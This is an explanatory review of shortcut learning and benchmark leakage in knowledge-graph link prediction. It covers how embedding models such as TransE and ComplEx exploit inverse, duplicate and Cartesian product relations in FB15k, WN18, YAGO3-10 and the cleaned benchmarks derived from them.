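# Shortcut learning and spurious correlations in link prediction: how trivial patterns and noisy links mislead embedding models

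## How link predictors learn and what counts as a shortcut

Link prediction is the task of inferring a graph's missing connections from its known ones. *A Survey on GNN-based Link Prediction* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists friend suggestions on social networks, product recommendations and citation networks among its uses. Biomedical researchers also use it to look for drugs that might treat a given disease. A link predictor is a model that learns from known links and proposes new ones, and researchers grade it on how well it recovers links they held back.

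A link prediction dataset may store the same relation twice, contain one answer that is nearly always right, or concentrate most of its links on a few nodes. A model that exploits such a pattern can score well without having learned what the relations mean. False records in the training data can also mislead models. How these models represent facts, how they train and how they are graded help explain these problems.

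### A small knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples (h, r, t), each linking a head entity h to a tail entity t by a named relation r. One example is (Ludwig van Beethoven, profession, Composer), from *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (Akrami, Saeef and colleagues, 2020). Large knowledge graphs such as Freebase and Wikidata are far from complete, so the task is to fill in the missing entity in (h, r, ?) or (?, r, t).

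Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues (2016), in *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction*, discuss a man named John, born in Athens, whose nationality is in question. With a few neighbours added, John's case makes a usable toy graph:

- (John, born_in, Athens)
- (Maria, born_in, Athens) and (Maria, nationality, Greece)
- (Claire, born_in, Lyon) and (Claire, nationality, France)
- (Athens, located_in, Greece) and (Lyon, located_in, France)

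If John was born in Athens, Greece is the obvious guess for the query (John, nationality, ?). That guess would usually be right, but Trouillon and colleagues point out that not everyone born in Athens is Greek.

### Turning a triple into a score

An embedding model learns a vector, called an embedding, for each entity and each relation. A score function combines the three vectors of a triple into one number, and a higher number means a more plausible fact.

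TransE, a model from 2013, treats a relation as a displacement. Its score is the negative distance between h + r and t:

$$f(h,r,t) = -\lVert \mathbf{h} + \mathbf{r} - \mathbf{t} \rVert$$

If Athens is at (1, 2), Greece is at (3, 2) and located_in is the displacement (2, 0), then Athens plus located_in lands exactly on Greece. The distance is zero, which is the best possible score. The same displacement takes Lyon at (1, 5) to France at (3, 5). The scheme has trouble when many heads share a tail. John and Maria were both born in Athens, so training pulls both of them towards the one point from which born_in leads to Athens. The nationality displacement that takes Maria to Greece will then take John there too, whether or not he is Greek.

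DistMult multiplies the three vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results:

$$f(h,r,t) = \sum_k h_k\, r_k\, t_k$$

DistMult can represent only symmetric relations because it scores a triple by multiplying its embeddings, and the order of multiplication doesn't change the product. It therefore always gives (Athens, located_in, Greece) and (Greece, located_in, Athens) the same score.

ComplEx repairs this by using complex numbers. It keeps the three-way product, replaces the tail's embedding by its complex conjugate (the imaginary part changes sign), and takes the real part of the sum:

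$$f(h,r,t) = \mathrm{Re}\Big(\sum_k r_k\, h_k\, \bar{t}_k\Big)$$

One coordinate is enough to show the effect. Let Athens be 1, and let Greece and located_in both be i. The forward triple scores i · 1 · (−i) = 1, while the reversed triple scores i · i · 1 = −1.

Trouillon and colleagues tested the difference on an artificial graph of 30 entities with one symmetric and one antisymmetric relation. DistMult predicted only the symmetric relation correctly. TransE also did poorly, particularly on the antisymmetric relation, although its formula does not force symmetry. DistMult still performed well on FB15k, a subset of Freebase that was long a standard benchmark. *Analysis of the Impact of Negative Sampling on Link Prediction* (2017) attributed this to the small number of asymmetric triples in the test data. If that is right, a model could get a respectable score on FB15k without being able to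 tell "Athens is in Greece" from "Greece is in Athens".

*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (Badreddine, van Krieken and Serafini, 2026) reports that DistMult, ComplEx and related older models remain particularly popular at large scale because they need little computation. The leading approach is now the graph neural network, which computes a node's vector from the vectors of its neighbours. Like the older models, most neural models for knowledge graphs end with a dot product between a query vector and the embedding of each candidate answer.

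### Negatives and the loss

A knowledge graph contains only triples that somebody took to be true, so it gives a model no false examples to learn from. The standard remedy is to create negatives by corrupting true triples. For example, replacing the tail of (Athens, located_in, Greece) with another entity might give (Athens, located_in, France). Nobody checks that the negatives are false, though. Replacing Maria with John in (Maria, nationality, Greece) gives (John, nationality, Greece), which may well be true and, if so, is a link the model should predict.

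Training adjusts the embeddings to reduce a loss. A common choice, and the one behind ComplEx, is the logistic loss

$$\log\big(1 + \exp(-y \cdot f(h,r,t))\big)$$

where y is +1 for a true triple and −1 for a negative. (A common alternative, the margin loss, asks only that a true triple outscore its corruption by a fixed amount.) For a true triple, a score of 0 costs 0.69, a score of 3 costs 0.05 and a score of −3 costs 3.05.

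The slope of this curve, the gradient, determines how strongly each example changes the embeddings. Its size is 1/(1 + exp(y · f)), which is 0.5, 0.05 and 0.95 for the same three scores. A triple that already has a correct score by a wide margin therefore has almost no further influence on training, which causes many of the problems described later.

### Grading by rank

Suppose Maria also holds French nationality, and researchers kept that triple out of the training data as a test. For the query (Maria, nationality, ?) the model scores every entity in the graph:

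| Candidate | Score | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | 4.1 | correct, already in the training data |
| Athens | 2.9 | wrong |
| France | 2.3 | correct, the test answer |
| Lyon | 0.4 | wrong |
| Claire | −0.6 | wrong |
| John | −1.1 | wrong |
| Maria | −1.8 | wrong |

France comes third. Greece ranks higher but is also correct, and penalising the model for that would be unfair, so filtered ranking removes the other known correct answers before scoring. France then moves up to rank 2, and its reciprocal rank is 1/2.

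Suppose the correct answers to two more test queries rank 1st and 5th. The mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, is then (1/2 + 1 + 1/5)/3 = 0.57. Hits@k is the share of queries with the correct answer among the first k, so here Hits@1 is 1/3 and Hits@3 is 2/3. Ties need to be broken at random, because a model that gave every candidate the same score would otherwise get a perfect result whenever the software listed the correct answer first. Evaluation details like this matter, as Sun, Vashishth and colleagues (2020) showed in *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* when they traced several very high published results to an inappropriate evaluation protocol.

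Work on graphs with a single kind of link often uses the AUC instead, which is the probability that a random true link outscores a random negative. Random scoring gives 0.5. In the table, France outscores four of the five wrong candidates, which gives 0.8. On a big graph, the AUC is much more forgiving than the reciprocal rank. FB15k has 14,951 entities, so a correct answer at rank 150 outscores 99% of the rest but has a reciprocal rank of 0.007.

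### Shortcuts, and three problems that look alike

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, such as real use. In its toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but it did no better than chance when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned their positions. A person would have used shape, and counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller. All three rules fitted the training pictures, and nothing in those pictures showed that shape was the intended one.

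A spurious correlation is an association in the dataset that doesn't reflect the relation the model is meant to learn, such as the one between corner and shape. A shortcut is a rule based on such a correlation, which a model trained on the dataset may or may not learn.

Writers often confuse three faults in link prediction that are worth distinguishing. One is leakage, where the training data contains information that gives away test answers and would be missing in real use. If the toy graph also included (Greece, contains, Athens), a model could answer (Athens, located_in, ?) by reversing that triple, but an editor who did not yet know where Athens was could not supply either triple. Akrami and colleagues found this kind of leakage throughout FB15k.

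The correlation between birthplace and nationality is real and will still hold when the model is deployed. But it makes most test queries too easy, so a high average score is weak evidence that the model predicts correctly for people who emigrated. A false record, such as (Lyon, located_in, Greece), is an error in the data. It doesn't leak answers, but it can lower the scores of nearby correct triples. Deleting triples fixes leakage, whereas a real correlation calls for separate scores on the hard cases, and false records first have to be found.

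### Why training settles on the shortcut

Suppose a model must predict whether each of 100 people is a Greek national. The label y is +1 or −1. The shortcut feature, birth in Greece, is +3 or −3, and its sign matches the label for 95 people. The intended feature, the combination of facts that determines citizenship, is +1 or −1 and matches the label for all 100. The shortcut has larger values to represent that it is easier to learn. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) analyse a model of this form in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*.

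A logistic model has one weight per feature, and both weights start at zero, so the prediction error is 0.5 for every example. With a learning rate of 1, the first full step raises the intended feature's weight to 0.5 and the shortcut's weight to 0.5 × 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 1.35, since the five exceptions cancel only five of the other 95 examples. The 95 typical people then score 4.55 in the right direction, and the five exceptions score 3.55 in the wrong one.

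Before the step, the 100 examples pulled on the intended feature with a total strength of 50. Afterwards, the 95 typical people pull with about 0.01 each, or 1.0 together, and the five exceptions pull with 0.97 each, or 4.9 together. The total has fallen to 5.9, and more than four fifths of it comes from the five exceptions. Without the shortcut, the total after one step would still have been about 38.

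*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the name gradient starvation for this effect. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) formally defined one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. In the paper's simplest demonstration, a slight shift of the data points let a network separate two classes along the horizontal axis alone, and the network then did not use the vertical axis. Longer training did not change this, nor did several standard regularisers or a different optimiser.

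In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) show that a shortcut dominates the early phase of training if its strength times (2α − 1) exceeds the strength of the intended feature, where α is the share of examples on which the shortcut agrees with the label. Taking strength as the square of the feature's value, the example above gives 9 × 0.9 = 8.1 for the shortcut and 1 for the intended feature. The proof covers an idealised network, but Fazla and Hashemi saw the same order of events in a real image classifier trained on birds, where the response to the background settled much faster than the response to the bird.

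With more training, the toy model recovers. The five exceptions gradually shrink the shortcut's weight and increase the intended weight, and by the 23rd step the model classifies all 100 people correctly. Recovery is slow even in this favorable setting. Nagarajan and colleagues proved, for a close relative of the logistic loss, that the shortcut's share of the output fades only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time, and more slowly the stronger the correlation. They also started with a balanced set of images and copied those that agreed with the shortcut until they outnumbered the rest ten to one. Networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the shortcut, although the copies added no new information.

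A model may never recover from a shortcut if it has another way to fit the exceptions. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 coordinates. One coordinate was a shortcut that was right 90% of the time, one matched the label perfectly, and the other 298 were noise. The model reached 100% accuracy in training. On test data where the shortcut was right only 10% of the time, it scored below 40%, and it was still no better than chance after 50,000 passes through the training data. It had used the shortcut to fit the 90% of training examples where the shortcut was right and the noise to memorise the rest, even though the perfect coordinate was available. An embedding model has a free vector for every entity, so it presumably has at least as much room to memorise its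 exceptions.

### How strong the preference for simple features is

Researchers call the general tendency simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces its decision boundary needs. In one experiment, they gave networks a simple feature that predicted the label 95% of the time, alongside complex features that predicted it perfectly. The networks reached about 95% accuracy on test data, and scrambling the simple feature cut their accuracy to 50%. Networks of the same design reached 100% when trained without the simple feature, so the design had enough capacity to learn the complex ones.

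A second experiment combined two pictures into one image, with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a car or truck. Four well-known image networks classified these images perfectly using only the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy on the vehicles alone.

Later work has confirmed the simplicity bias but also found limits to it. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) defined the bias rigorously for small networks and showed that it occurs in them. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returned to the digit-and-vehicle pictures and, by treating the top-ranked spectral components of a network as its most important features, found networks that do use the vehicle. The extreme form of the bias, in which a network ignores the complex feature entirely, is therefore not inevitable. The cause is also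 less settled than the worked example might suggest. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) cites evidence that the architecture alone can produce the bias, whatever the training procedure. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) found that ordinary gradient descent performed better than Muon, an optimiser that learns features more evenly, when the spurious feature was weak, but worse when it was strong.

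Whether a network learns a shortcut may depend on the amount of training data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) proposes that a network behaves like an efficient compressor. Each rule requires some bits to describe, plus extra bits for each example it predicts imperfectly, and the network learns the rule with the smallest total. A shortcut that is right 95% of the time requires at least 0.29 extra bits per example. If a perfect rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut, its total becomes smaller after about 7,000 examples. If the shortcut is right 99% of the time, this takes about 25,000 examples. On images of coloured digits, the dataset sizes at which the theory predicted a switch correlated at 0.976 with the sizes at which real networks switched.

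This seems to conflict with Geirhos and colleagues, who warn that shortcut opportunities rarely disappear when a dataset grows. The compression formula suggests that both can be right, because more data helps only if some of it contradicts the shortcut. When the shortcut is always right, as with a relation that the dataset always stores in both directions, new examples need no extra bits to correct it, so the model never switches away from it.

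None of these experiments used a link predictor, but the starvation argument assumes little more than a logistic-type loss and features of unequal strength. Models such as ComplEx have both.

### Why a random test set misses the problem

The usual way to test a link predictor is to set aside a random portion of the known triples and train on the rest. Because the portion is random, patterns in the training data are about as common in the test data. For example, if birthplace matches nationality for 95% of the people in the training data, it will match for about 95% of those in the test data.

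In a hypothetical random test, two models predict the nationality of 1,000 held-out people. The first uses only birthplace and gets 950 right. The second has learned what determines nationality but is wrong for 6% of people in every group, so it gets 940 right. The first model scores higher overall, but among the 50 people whose nationality differs from their country of birth, it gets none right and the second gets 47.

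Geirhos and colleagues point out that when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, no score can separate the intended rule from a shortcut that fits equally well. Collecting more test triples of the same kind makes the score more precise but still can't distinguish the two. Exposing the shortcut requires test data that break the regularity it relies on, separate results for the exceptions, or a comparison with a trivial baseline that uses only the suspected shortcut. Random splitting itself causes leakage when the graph stores a fact in two forms, because it will often put one form in the test set and leave the other in training.

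## Inverse, duplicate and Cartesian product relations in standard benchmarks

FB15k and WN18, the datasets used to test most embedding models of the 2010s, store most of their facts in two forms. Antoine Bordes and colleagues, who introduced TransE, built both in 2013. For FB15k, they took the Freebase entities that also appeared in Wikipedia and occurred at least 100 times in Freebase, and kept only relations with at least 100 triples. That left 1,345 relations and 592,213 triples, which they split at random into training, validation and test sets. WN18 comes from WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning. It has 151,442 triples, 40,943 entities and 18 relations.

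Freebase entered each new fact as a pair of triples, one in each direction. For example, it linked the film *A Room With A View* to its director, James Ivory, and James Ivory back to the film. WordNet also has inverse relations, such as flower being a hypernym (a broader term) of sunflower and sunflower being a hyponym (a narrower term) of flower. Fourteen of WN18's relations form seven such pairs, and three more are symmetric, so each is its own inverse. A random split of either dataset therefore leaks test answers by putting the reverse of many test triples in the training set.

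### Two baselines that exposed the leak

*Observed versus latent features for knowledge base and text inference* (Toutanova and Chen, 2015) reports that 81% of test triples in FB15k and 94% in WN18 contain two entities that are already directly linked in the training data. The count includes any relation in either direction, so a person's place of birth would count as a link for a query about their place of death. Later papers often quote the 81% as the share of test triples with an inverse in training, but that share is about 70%.

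Toutanova and Chen then built a baseline that has no entity embeddings and learns one weight for every pair of relations. For example, the weight for contains and located_in raises the score of (Athens, located_in, Greece) if the training data include (Greece, contains, Athens). On FB15k this baseline reached an MRR of 0.779, against 0.555 for DistMult under the same conditions. On WN18 it reached 0.938, against 0.890 for the best earlier model. Toutanova and Chen were surprised that the embedding models did so much worse with the same information. Embedding models in 2015 were therefore not yet fully exploiting the leak.

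Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, replaced the learned weights with a fixed rule. For every pair of relations, the rule counts how often a training triple (s, r₁, o) comes with its counterpart (o, r₂, s). Even a perfect inverse pair will lack some counterparts, because the random split moved them out of the training set. Validation and test triples make up 18.4% of FB15k, so about 82% of a perfect pair's training triples would still have their counterparts. The rule therefore accepts two relations as inverses if the frequency is at least 0.99 − 0.184 = 0.806. To answer a test query, it looks up the reverse triple and ranks the matching entity first, or guesses if there is no match.

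On WN18 this rule ranked the right answer first for 95.3% of queries, compared with 93.6% for ComplEx. On FB15k the figures were 65.8% and 59.9%. ComplEx did better on FB15k's Hits@10, with 84.0% against the rule's 66.0%, because the rule has no basis for ranking answers when no reverse triple exists. The embedding models had therefore learned more than inverses, although the Hits@1 scores alone did not show this.

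### Why embedding models learn inverses so easily

Suppose the toy graph contains both (Athens, located_in, Greece) and (Greece, contains, Athens). TransE then tries to satisfy Athens + located_in = Greece and Greece + contains = Athens. Adding the two equations gives located_in + contains = 0, so one relation vector must be the negative of the other. With located_in at (2, 0), contains has to be (−2, 0). In general, once r₂ = −r₁,

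$$\lVert \mathbf{t} + \mathbf{r}_2 - \mathbf{h} \rVert = \lVert \mathbf{t} - \mathbf{r}_1 - \mathbf{h} \rVert = \lVert \mathbf{h} + \mathbf{r}_1 - \mathbf{t} \rVert$$

and a triple always gets the same score as its reverse. If (Lyon, located_in, France) is in the test set and (France, contains, Lyon) is in the training set, then every training step that improves the second improves the first by the same amount. The model is in effect training on the test answer.

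DistMult captures inverse relations even more easily. Its product ignores the order of the entities, so it scores both directions equally when the two relations have the same vector. ComplEx needs the second relation vector to be the complex conjugate of the first. In each of the three models, thousands of triples push a single pair of relation vectors towards one simple condition, and hardly any push against it.

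Symmetric relations are harder for TransE because r would have to equal −r. The vector r would then be zero, and the model would have to put the two entities at the same point. DistMult does not have this problem, and ComplEx can represent a symmetric relation with a real-valued relation vector.

Kim and Kim (2026) show in *Pattern Over-Generalization of Knowledge Graph Embedding* that if TransE or one of several successors fits one instance of such a pattern exactly, it must apply the pattern to every entity in the graph. The entity vectors cancel out of the condition, as they did above, and only relation vectors remain. This is a problem for rare patterns. Kim and Kim found that 65% of compositions (patterns in which two relations in a row imply a third) in FB15k-237 have ten instances or fewer.

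Kim and Kim's model, PogRE, represents each relation with a full matrix instead of a vector. One instance then establishes the pattern only for entities whose embeddings point in the same direction as the one observed. The pattern becomes universal after d + 1 independent instances, where d is the number of dimensions in an entity's embedding, or about 1,500 instances for FB15k-237. This keeps the model from generalizing from rare coincidences, but it would still learn an inverse pair with thousands of triples. Kim and Kim acknowledge that their method relies on frequency and ignores what the relations mean.

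### The audit of 2020

To measure how much of the models' apparent accuracy came from redundant triples, Akrami and colleagues first had to identify the version of Freebase that FB15k came from, because FB15k's creators could not remember. The best match was a snapshot from 5 May 2013, which contains 99.54% of FB15k's triples and lists which relations are the reverse of each other. Using that list, they found that 41,529 of FB15k's 59,071 test triples (70.3%) have their reverse in the training set. For WN18, the share is 93%.

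They also wrote their own counting rule, which treats two relations as equivalent, or as inverses, when more than 80% of their entity pairs coincide. It answers a test query by searching the training set for a triple that links the same two entities through the equivalent or inverse relation. The table compares this rule with the best embedding models in their experiments, which were RotatE, which represents a relation as a rotation; TuckER, which factorises the whole graph as a three-way table; and ConvE, the convolutional network that Dettmers and colleagues introduced.

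| Dataset | Test triples with a twin in training | Counting rule, Hits@1 | Best embedding model, Hits@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k | 70% (reverse) | 71.6% | 73.8% (RotatE) |
| WN18 | 93% (reverse) | 96.4% | 94.6% (TuckER) |
| YAGO3-10 | 51% (duplicate) | 51.6% | 46.2% (ConvE) |
| WN18RR | 34% (reverse) | 34.8% | 42.8% (TuckER) |
| FB15k-237 | none | 1.1% | 26.2% (TuckER) |

The rule's score stays close to the share of test triples with a twin. On the three datasets where more than half of the test triples have one, the embedding models do only slightly better than the rule, or worse.

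FB15k-237 and WN18RR are versions of FB15k and WN18 with inverse pairs removed. RotatE's MRR falls from 0.791 on FB15k to 0.337 on FB15k-237, and from 0.95 on WN18 to 0.476 on WN18RR. The MRR of AMIE, which mines logical rules and uses no embeddings, falls from 0.797 on FB15k to 0.308 on FB15k-237, so the problem is not limited to embedding models.

Those comparisons are between different datasets, and the cleaned ones have less training data, which could explain part of the fall. Comparing relations within FB15k avoids this problem. ConvE's Hits@1 was 64.3% on relations with redundant triples and 37.3% on relations without any.

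Akrami and colleagues also suspected that much of the progress since TransE had come from reverse triples. On FB15k, ComplEx had a Hits@10 of 83.2%, compared with 62.4% for TransE. On FB15k-237, TransE did better, with 47.5% to ComplEx's 42.3%. They also found that 95% of the FB15k test triples on which ComplEx beat TransE by Hits@1 had a reverse or duplicate in the training data, compared with at least 70% of all FB15k test triples.

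Later results soften this finding. Rossi, Firmani and Merialdo (2021), in *Knowledge Graph Embeddings or Bias Graph Embeddings?*, used runs in which ComplEx had an MRR of 0.367 on FB15k-237 and TransE had 0.310. The score functions were the same as in 2020, so the different figures presumably come from the training. ComplEx's lead over TransE was still about four times as large on FB15k (0.855 against 0.628), which suggests that most of the lead there depended on the leak but some of it was real.

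### Duplicate relations

Inverse pairs were the easiest redundancy to find, because Freebase labelled them. To find the rest, Akrami and colleagues compared the entity pairs of every two relations. Let T be the set of (head, tail) pairs that a relation links, and |r| the number of its triples. Two relations count as near-duplicates if

$$\frac{|T_{r_1} \cap T_{r_2}|}{|r_1|} > 0.8 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{|T_{r_1} \cap T_{r_2}|}{|r_2|} > 0.8$$

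Swapping head and tail in one of the two sets gives the test for reverse duplicates.

One pair of relations that meets the condition concerns football. The first links a position, such as goalkeeper, to the people who have played there, and the second links a position to the people who play there for a particular team. The entity pairs they share make up 0.87 of the first relation and 0.97 of the second. The relations mean different things, but most players keep the same position throughout their careers, so a model can answer a query about one relation by copying from the other.

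FB15k has 84 pairs of near-duplicate relations and 67 pairs of reverse duplicates. They affect the overall score less than inverses do, since only 2,701 test triples have a duplicate in the training set and 1,847 have a reverse duplicate. But ConvE reached an MRR of 0.948 on these relations, compared with 0.444 on relations with none of the flaws discussed here.

### Cartesian product relations

Some relations hold between every head and every tail that they involve. Every city has a climate in every month, and every team in a given sports league has the same set of positions. Akrami and colleagues call these Cartesian product relations and find them by their density:

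$$\frac{|r|}{|S_r| \times |O_r|} > 0.8$$

Here S is the set of entities that appear as heads of the relation, and O is the set that appear as tails. If a graph has 50 cities and 12 months, there are 600 possible links. If 540 of them are in the data, the density is 0.9, and anyone can fill in the other 60 by assuming that every city is linked to every month, with no knowledge of the weather.

In FB15k, 142 of the 1,345 relations meet the condition for a Cartesian product relation. On nine of them, a rule that predicts every missing subject-object combination had an average Hits@10 of 98.3%, compared with 96.3% for TransE. Neither figure is very informative, because these links are hardly worth predicting. The predictions are also hard to grade, because many are true links that FB15k lacks, and the benchmark counts them as errors. For one relation, between diets and the ingredients they allow,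 the rule's MRR rose from 0.43 to 0.60 when Akrami and colleagues checked its answers against all of Freebase. The 142 relations account for only 13,038 triples, about 2% of the dataset, so they distort results for individual relations much more than the average.

Many of these relations exist because of how FB15k's makers simplified Freebase. A triple can link only two things, so Freebase used mediator nodes to represent facts that involve more, with each node standing for a whole fact. For Tokyo's climate, one edge labelled climate runs from Tokyo to a mediator node, another labelled month runs from that node to January, and a third gives the average low temperature, 34 degrees Fahrenheit. FB15k leaves out the mediator nodes and joins two edges into one, so Tokyo links directly to January by a relation called climate-month. This omits the temperature, which is the part somebody might want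 to predict.

About two thirds of FB15k's triples are joined edges of this kind. They produced 60% of its Cartesian product relations, and 80 of the 84 near-duplicate pairs contain at least one joined relation. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (2020) explains that joining creates so much redundancy because it replaces a mediator node with links between every pair of its neighbours. A node with four neighbours becomes six links, or twelve triples if each link runs both ways. Joining also changes the meaning, since a joined edge records only that something happened at least once. In the football example, the mediator node connects a player, a team and a position. Without it, the link between player and position no longer includes the team, which was the only thing that distinguished it from the career-long relation.

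### YAGO3-10

Dettmers and colleagues advised researchers to replace FB15k and WN18 with FB15k-237, WN18RR and YAGO3-10. YAGO3-10 is an extract from YAGO3, a knowledge graph derived from Wikipedia and WordNet. It has 123,182 entities and over a million triples, many of them about people. The inverse rule used by Dettmers and colleagues had a Hits@1 of only 1% on YAGO3-10, so the dataset seemed clean.

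The rule covered only reversed triples, but most of YAGO3-10's redundant triples run in the same direction. Two relations, isAffiliatedTo and playsFor, make up 65% of the training set and 63% of the test set. Of the entity pairs linked by isAffiliatedTo, 75% are also linked by playsFor, and 87% of the playsFor pairs are also linked by isAffiliatedTo. The 75% overlap is just below the 0.8 threshold, but Akrami and colleagues still treat the two relations as near-duplicates. For 2,561 of the 5,000 test triples, the training set contains the same two entities linked by the other relation.

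RotatE had an MRR of 0.612 on the two relations and 0.304 on the rest. When Akrami and colleagues removed playsFor and the redundant symmetric triples, RotatE's overall MRR fell from 0.499 to 0.214. Rossi and colleagues kept the training data unchanged and removed only the test predictions that could be inferred from a co-occurring relation, which lowered ComplEx's Hits@1 from 50.1% to 23.2%.

How well a trivial rule does on YAGO3-10 depends partly on how it orders its matches, because looking up the duplicate relation often produces a list. A footballer, for example, may have played for many clubs. Akrami and colleagues' rule beat every embedding model they tried. *Revisiting Evaluation of Knowledge Base Completion Models* (Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh, 2020) also looked up the duplicate relation, but ordered the matches by how many links each entity has. This rule had a Hits@1 of 24.2%,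 well below RotatE's 38.2% in the same study.

### Are the cleaned datasets clean?

Toutanova and Chen built FB15k-237 from the 401 most frequent relations in FB15k. Where two relations shared at least 97% of their entity pairs, in the same or the opposite direction, they kept only one, which left 237 relations. They then deleted every validation and test triple whose entities were directly linked in the training data. This last step is severe, and they admitted that such links could legitimately exist in practice. Akrami and colleagues object that it may remove useful cases. For example, many people die where they were born, but their places of birth and death are separate facts.

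The procedure removed the leak. The relation-pair baseline's MRR fell from 0.779 on FB15k to 0.063 on FB15k-237, where a combination of DistMult and a simpler embedding model had 0.266. However, the procedure did not remove Cartesian product relations. All five embedding models that Akrami and colleagues checked had a perfect MRR on the relation between Olympic Games and types of medal, and three of them scored 0.98 on the relation between cities and months. The three such relations they list have only 181 triples in total, so they have little effect on the average. Common answers are a more important weakness of FB15k-237 and are discussed in a later case.

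To create WN18RR, Dettmers and colleagues kept one relation from each inverse pair, but they also kept the three symmetric relations. The largest, derivationally_related_form, links words with a common root, such as "question" and "inquire" in one WordNet entry, and accounts for more than a third of the training triples. If the test set has one of its triples in one direction, the training set usually has it in the other. This is the case for 1,052 of the 3,134 test triples in WN18RR. Deleting test triples whose entities are directly linked in training, as Toutanova and Chen did, would have removed all 1,052.

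In the paper that introduced WN18RR, Dettmers and colleagues reported that the inverse rule had a Hits@1 of 35% on the dataset, which they attributed to symmetric relations such as similar_to. They still recommended the dataset as one that a single rule could not easily complete.

Rossi and colleagues measured the effect by removing the symmetric cases from the test set without retraining the models. ComplEx's Hits@1 fell from 44.3% to 16.1%, and TuckER's from 42.9% to 14.1%. AnyBURL, a rule-learning system, fell almost as far, from 45.8% to 18.4%. TransE, which can't represent symmetric relations properly, improved slightly, from 2.8% to 4.2%. Judging by these figures, ComplEx answered nearly every symmetric case correctly, since scoring 100% on a third of the test set and 16.1% on the rest gives a total of 44%. Pezeshkpour and colleagues had already found that embedding models could reach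 an MRR above 0.95 on this third.

Removing both inverse and symmetric cases from WN18 likewise lowered ComplEx's score from 94.4% to 21.5%. By this measure, ComplEx does no better on the remaining cases in WN18RR than on those in WN18. WN18RR has a smaller share of easy questions, but they are as easy as the ones in WN18.

It isn't clear how much better a model could do on the remaining test facts. Rossi and colleagues wonder whether even a person could infer most of them from the training data. If not, a Hits@1 of 16% might be close to the best possible score, and a low score would be due more to the test set than to the model. They proposed testing this with human workers.

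### Are inverse relations knowledge worth testing?

A model that learns that `contains` is the inverse of `located_in` has learned something true. Symmetry and inversion are part of what relations mean, and Kim and Kim call it crucial for embedding models to capture them. *Graph Pattern Entity Ranking Model for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2019) defended WN18 along similar lines, arguing that link prediction models should do well on it because WordNet is carefully curated and has few missing or wrong facts. On this view, a high score on WN18 is an achievement, and removing the inverse pairs penalises models for learning them.

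Akrami and colleagues answer that both directions of a fact enter Freebase and WordNet together, so a model asked to fill a real gap never has the reverse triple to work from. The random split leaves one direction present and the other missing, which does not happen when these graphs are used in practice. A model may well have learned inversion, but this kind of test can't show that it will find missing facts.

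I think the answer works for FB15k and WN18, but it doesn't cover every graph. When someone merges two databases, one may use *contains* and the other *located_in*. Akrami and colleagues accept that some reverse triples are worth predicting when the relations are only correlated or their data was added separately. YAGO3-10 is a mild example. Thirteen percent of its *playsFor* pairs have no matching *isAffiliatedTo* triple, although anyone who plays for a club is affiliated with it. A link predictor could usefully supply these missing facts.

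A one-line rule could also supply them. Toutanova and Chen designed FB15k-237 on the assumption that the owner of a graph has already run such rules and wants help with what is left. On that assumption, an embedding model would have to be useful where the pattern holds only some of the time. A quarter of the isAffiliatedTo pairs have no playsFor triple, and some of those people presumably never played for the organisation in question. A model that used other facts about people to identify the players would have learned more than the overlap between the two relations. Measuring that requires scoring the exceptions separately.

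### Which benchmarks researchers still use

Researchers were slow to act on the warnings. *Modeling Relational Data with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2017) described much of the task on FB15k and WN18 as memorisation and made FB15k-237 its main benchmark, but it also reported results on the older two because they were still widely used. In 2020, Akrami and colleagues argued that nobody should use those two datasets any more.

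Most recent work has moved to the cleaned versions. Tran and Takasu (2025), in *KG20C & KG20C-QA*, describe WN18RR and FB15k-237 as dominant and say these datasets removed the leakage, which is only partly true of WN18RR. *Knowledge Graph Embeddings with Representing Relations as Annular Sectors* (2025), *Relations Are Channels* (2026), and Kim and Kim's paper use both datasets along with the original YAGO3-10, which contains duplicates, although Akrami and colleagues had published a version without them.

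FB15k and WN18 also remain in use. *Graph Collaborative Attention Network for Link Prediction in Knowledge Graphs* (2025) lists both FB15k and FB15k-237 among its datasets. *CORE* (2026), which models relations as regions on a torus, reports results on all four benchmarks. It acknowledges that inverse relations cause leakage in FB15k but still presents its FB15k scores as evidence that its model is superior.

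Scores on the cleaned datasets also need careful reading. Kim and Kim's PogRE has an MRR of 0.506 on WN18RR. If it is nearly perfect on the symmetric third, as earlier models were, it averages about 0.26 on the rest. On FB15k-237, PogRE has 0.369, and its paper lists ComplEx at 0.247, a 2017 result from Dettmers and colleagues. In the runs that Rossi and colleagues used, ComplEx had 0.367. Those runs also put ComplEx ahead on YAGO3-10, with 0.577 against 0.556 for PogRE. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the groups used different settings, but the results make it hard to claim that ten years of new score functions have made a large difference.

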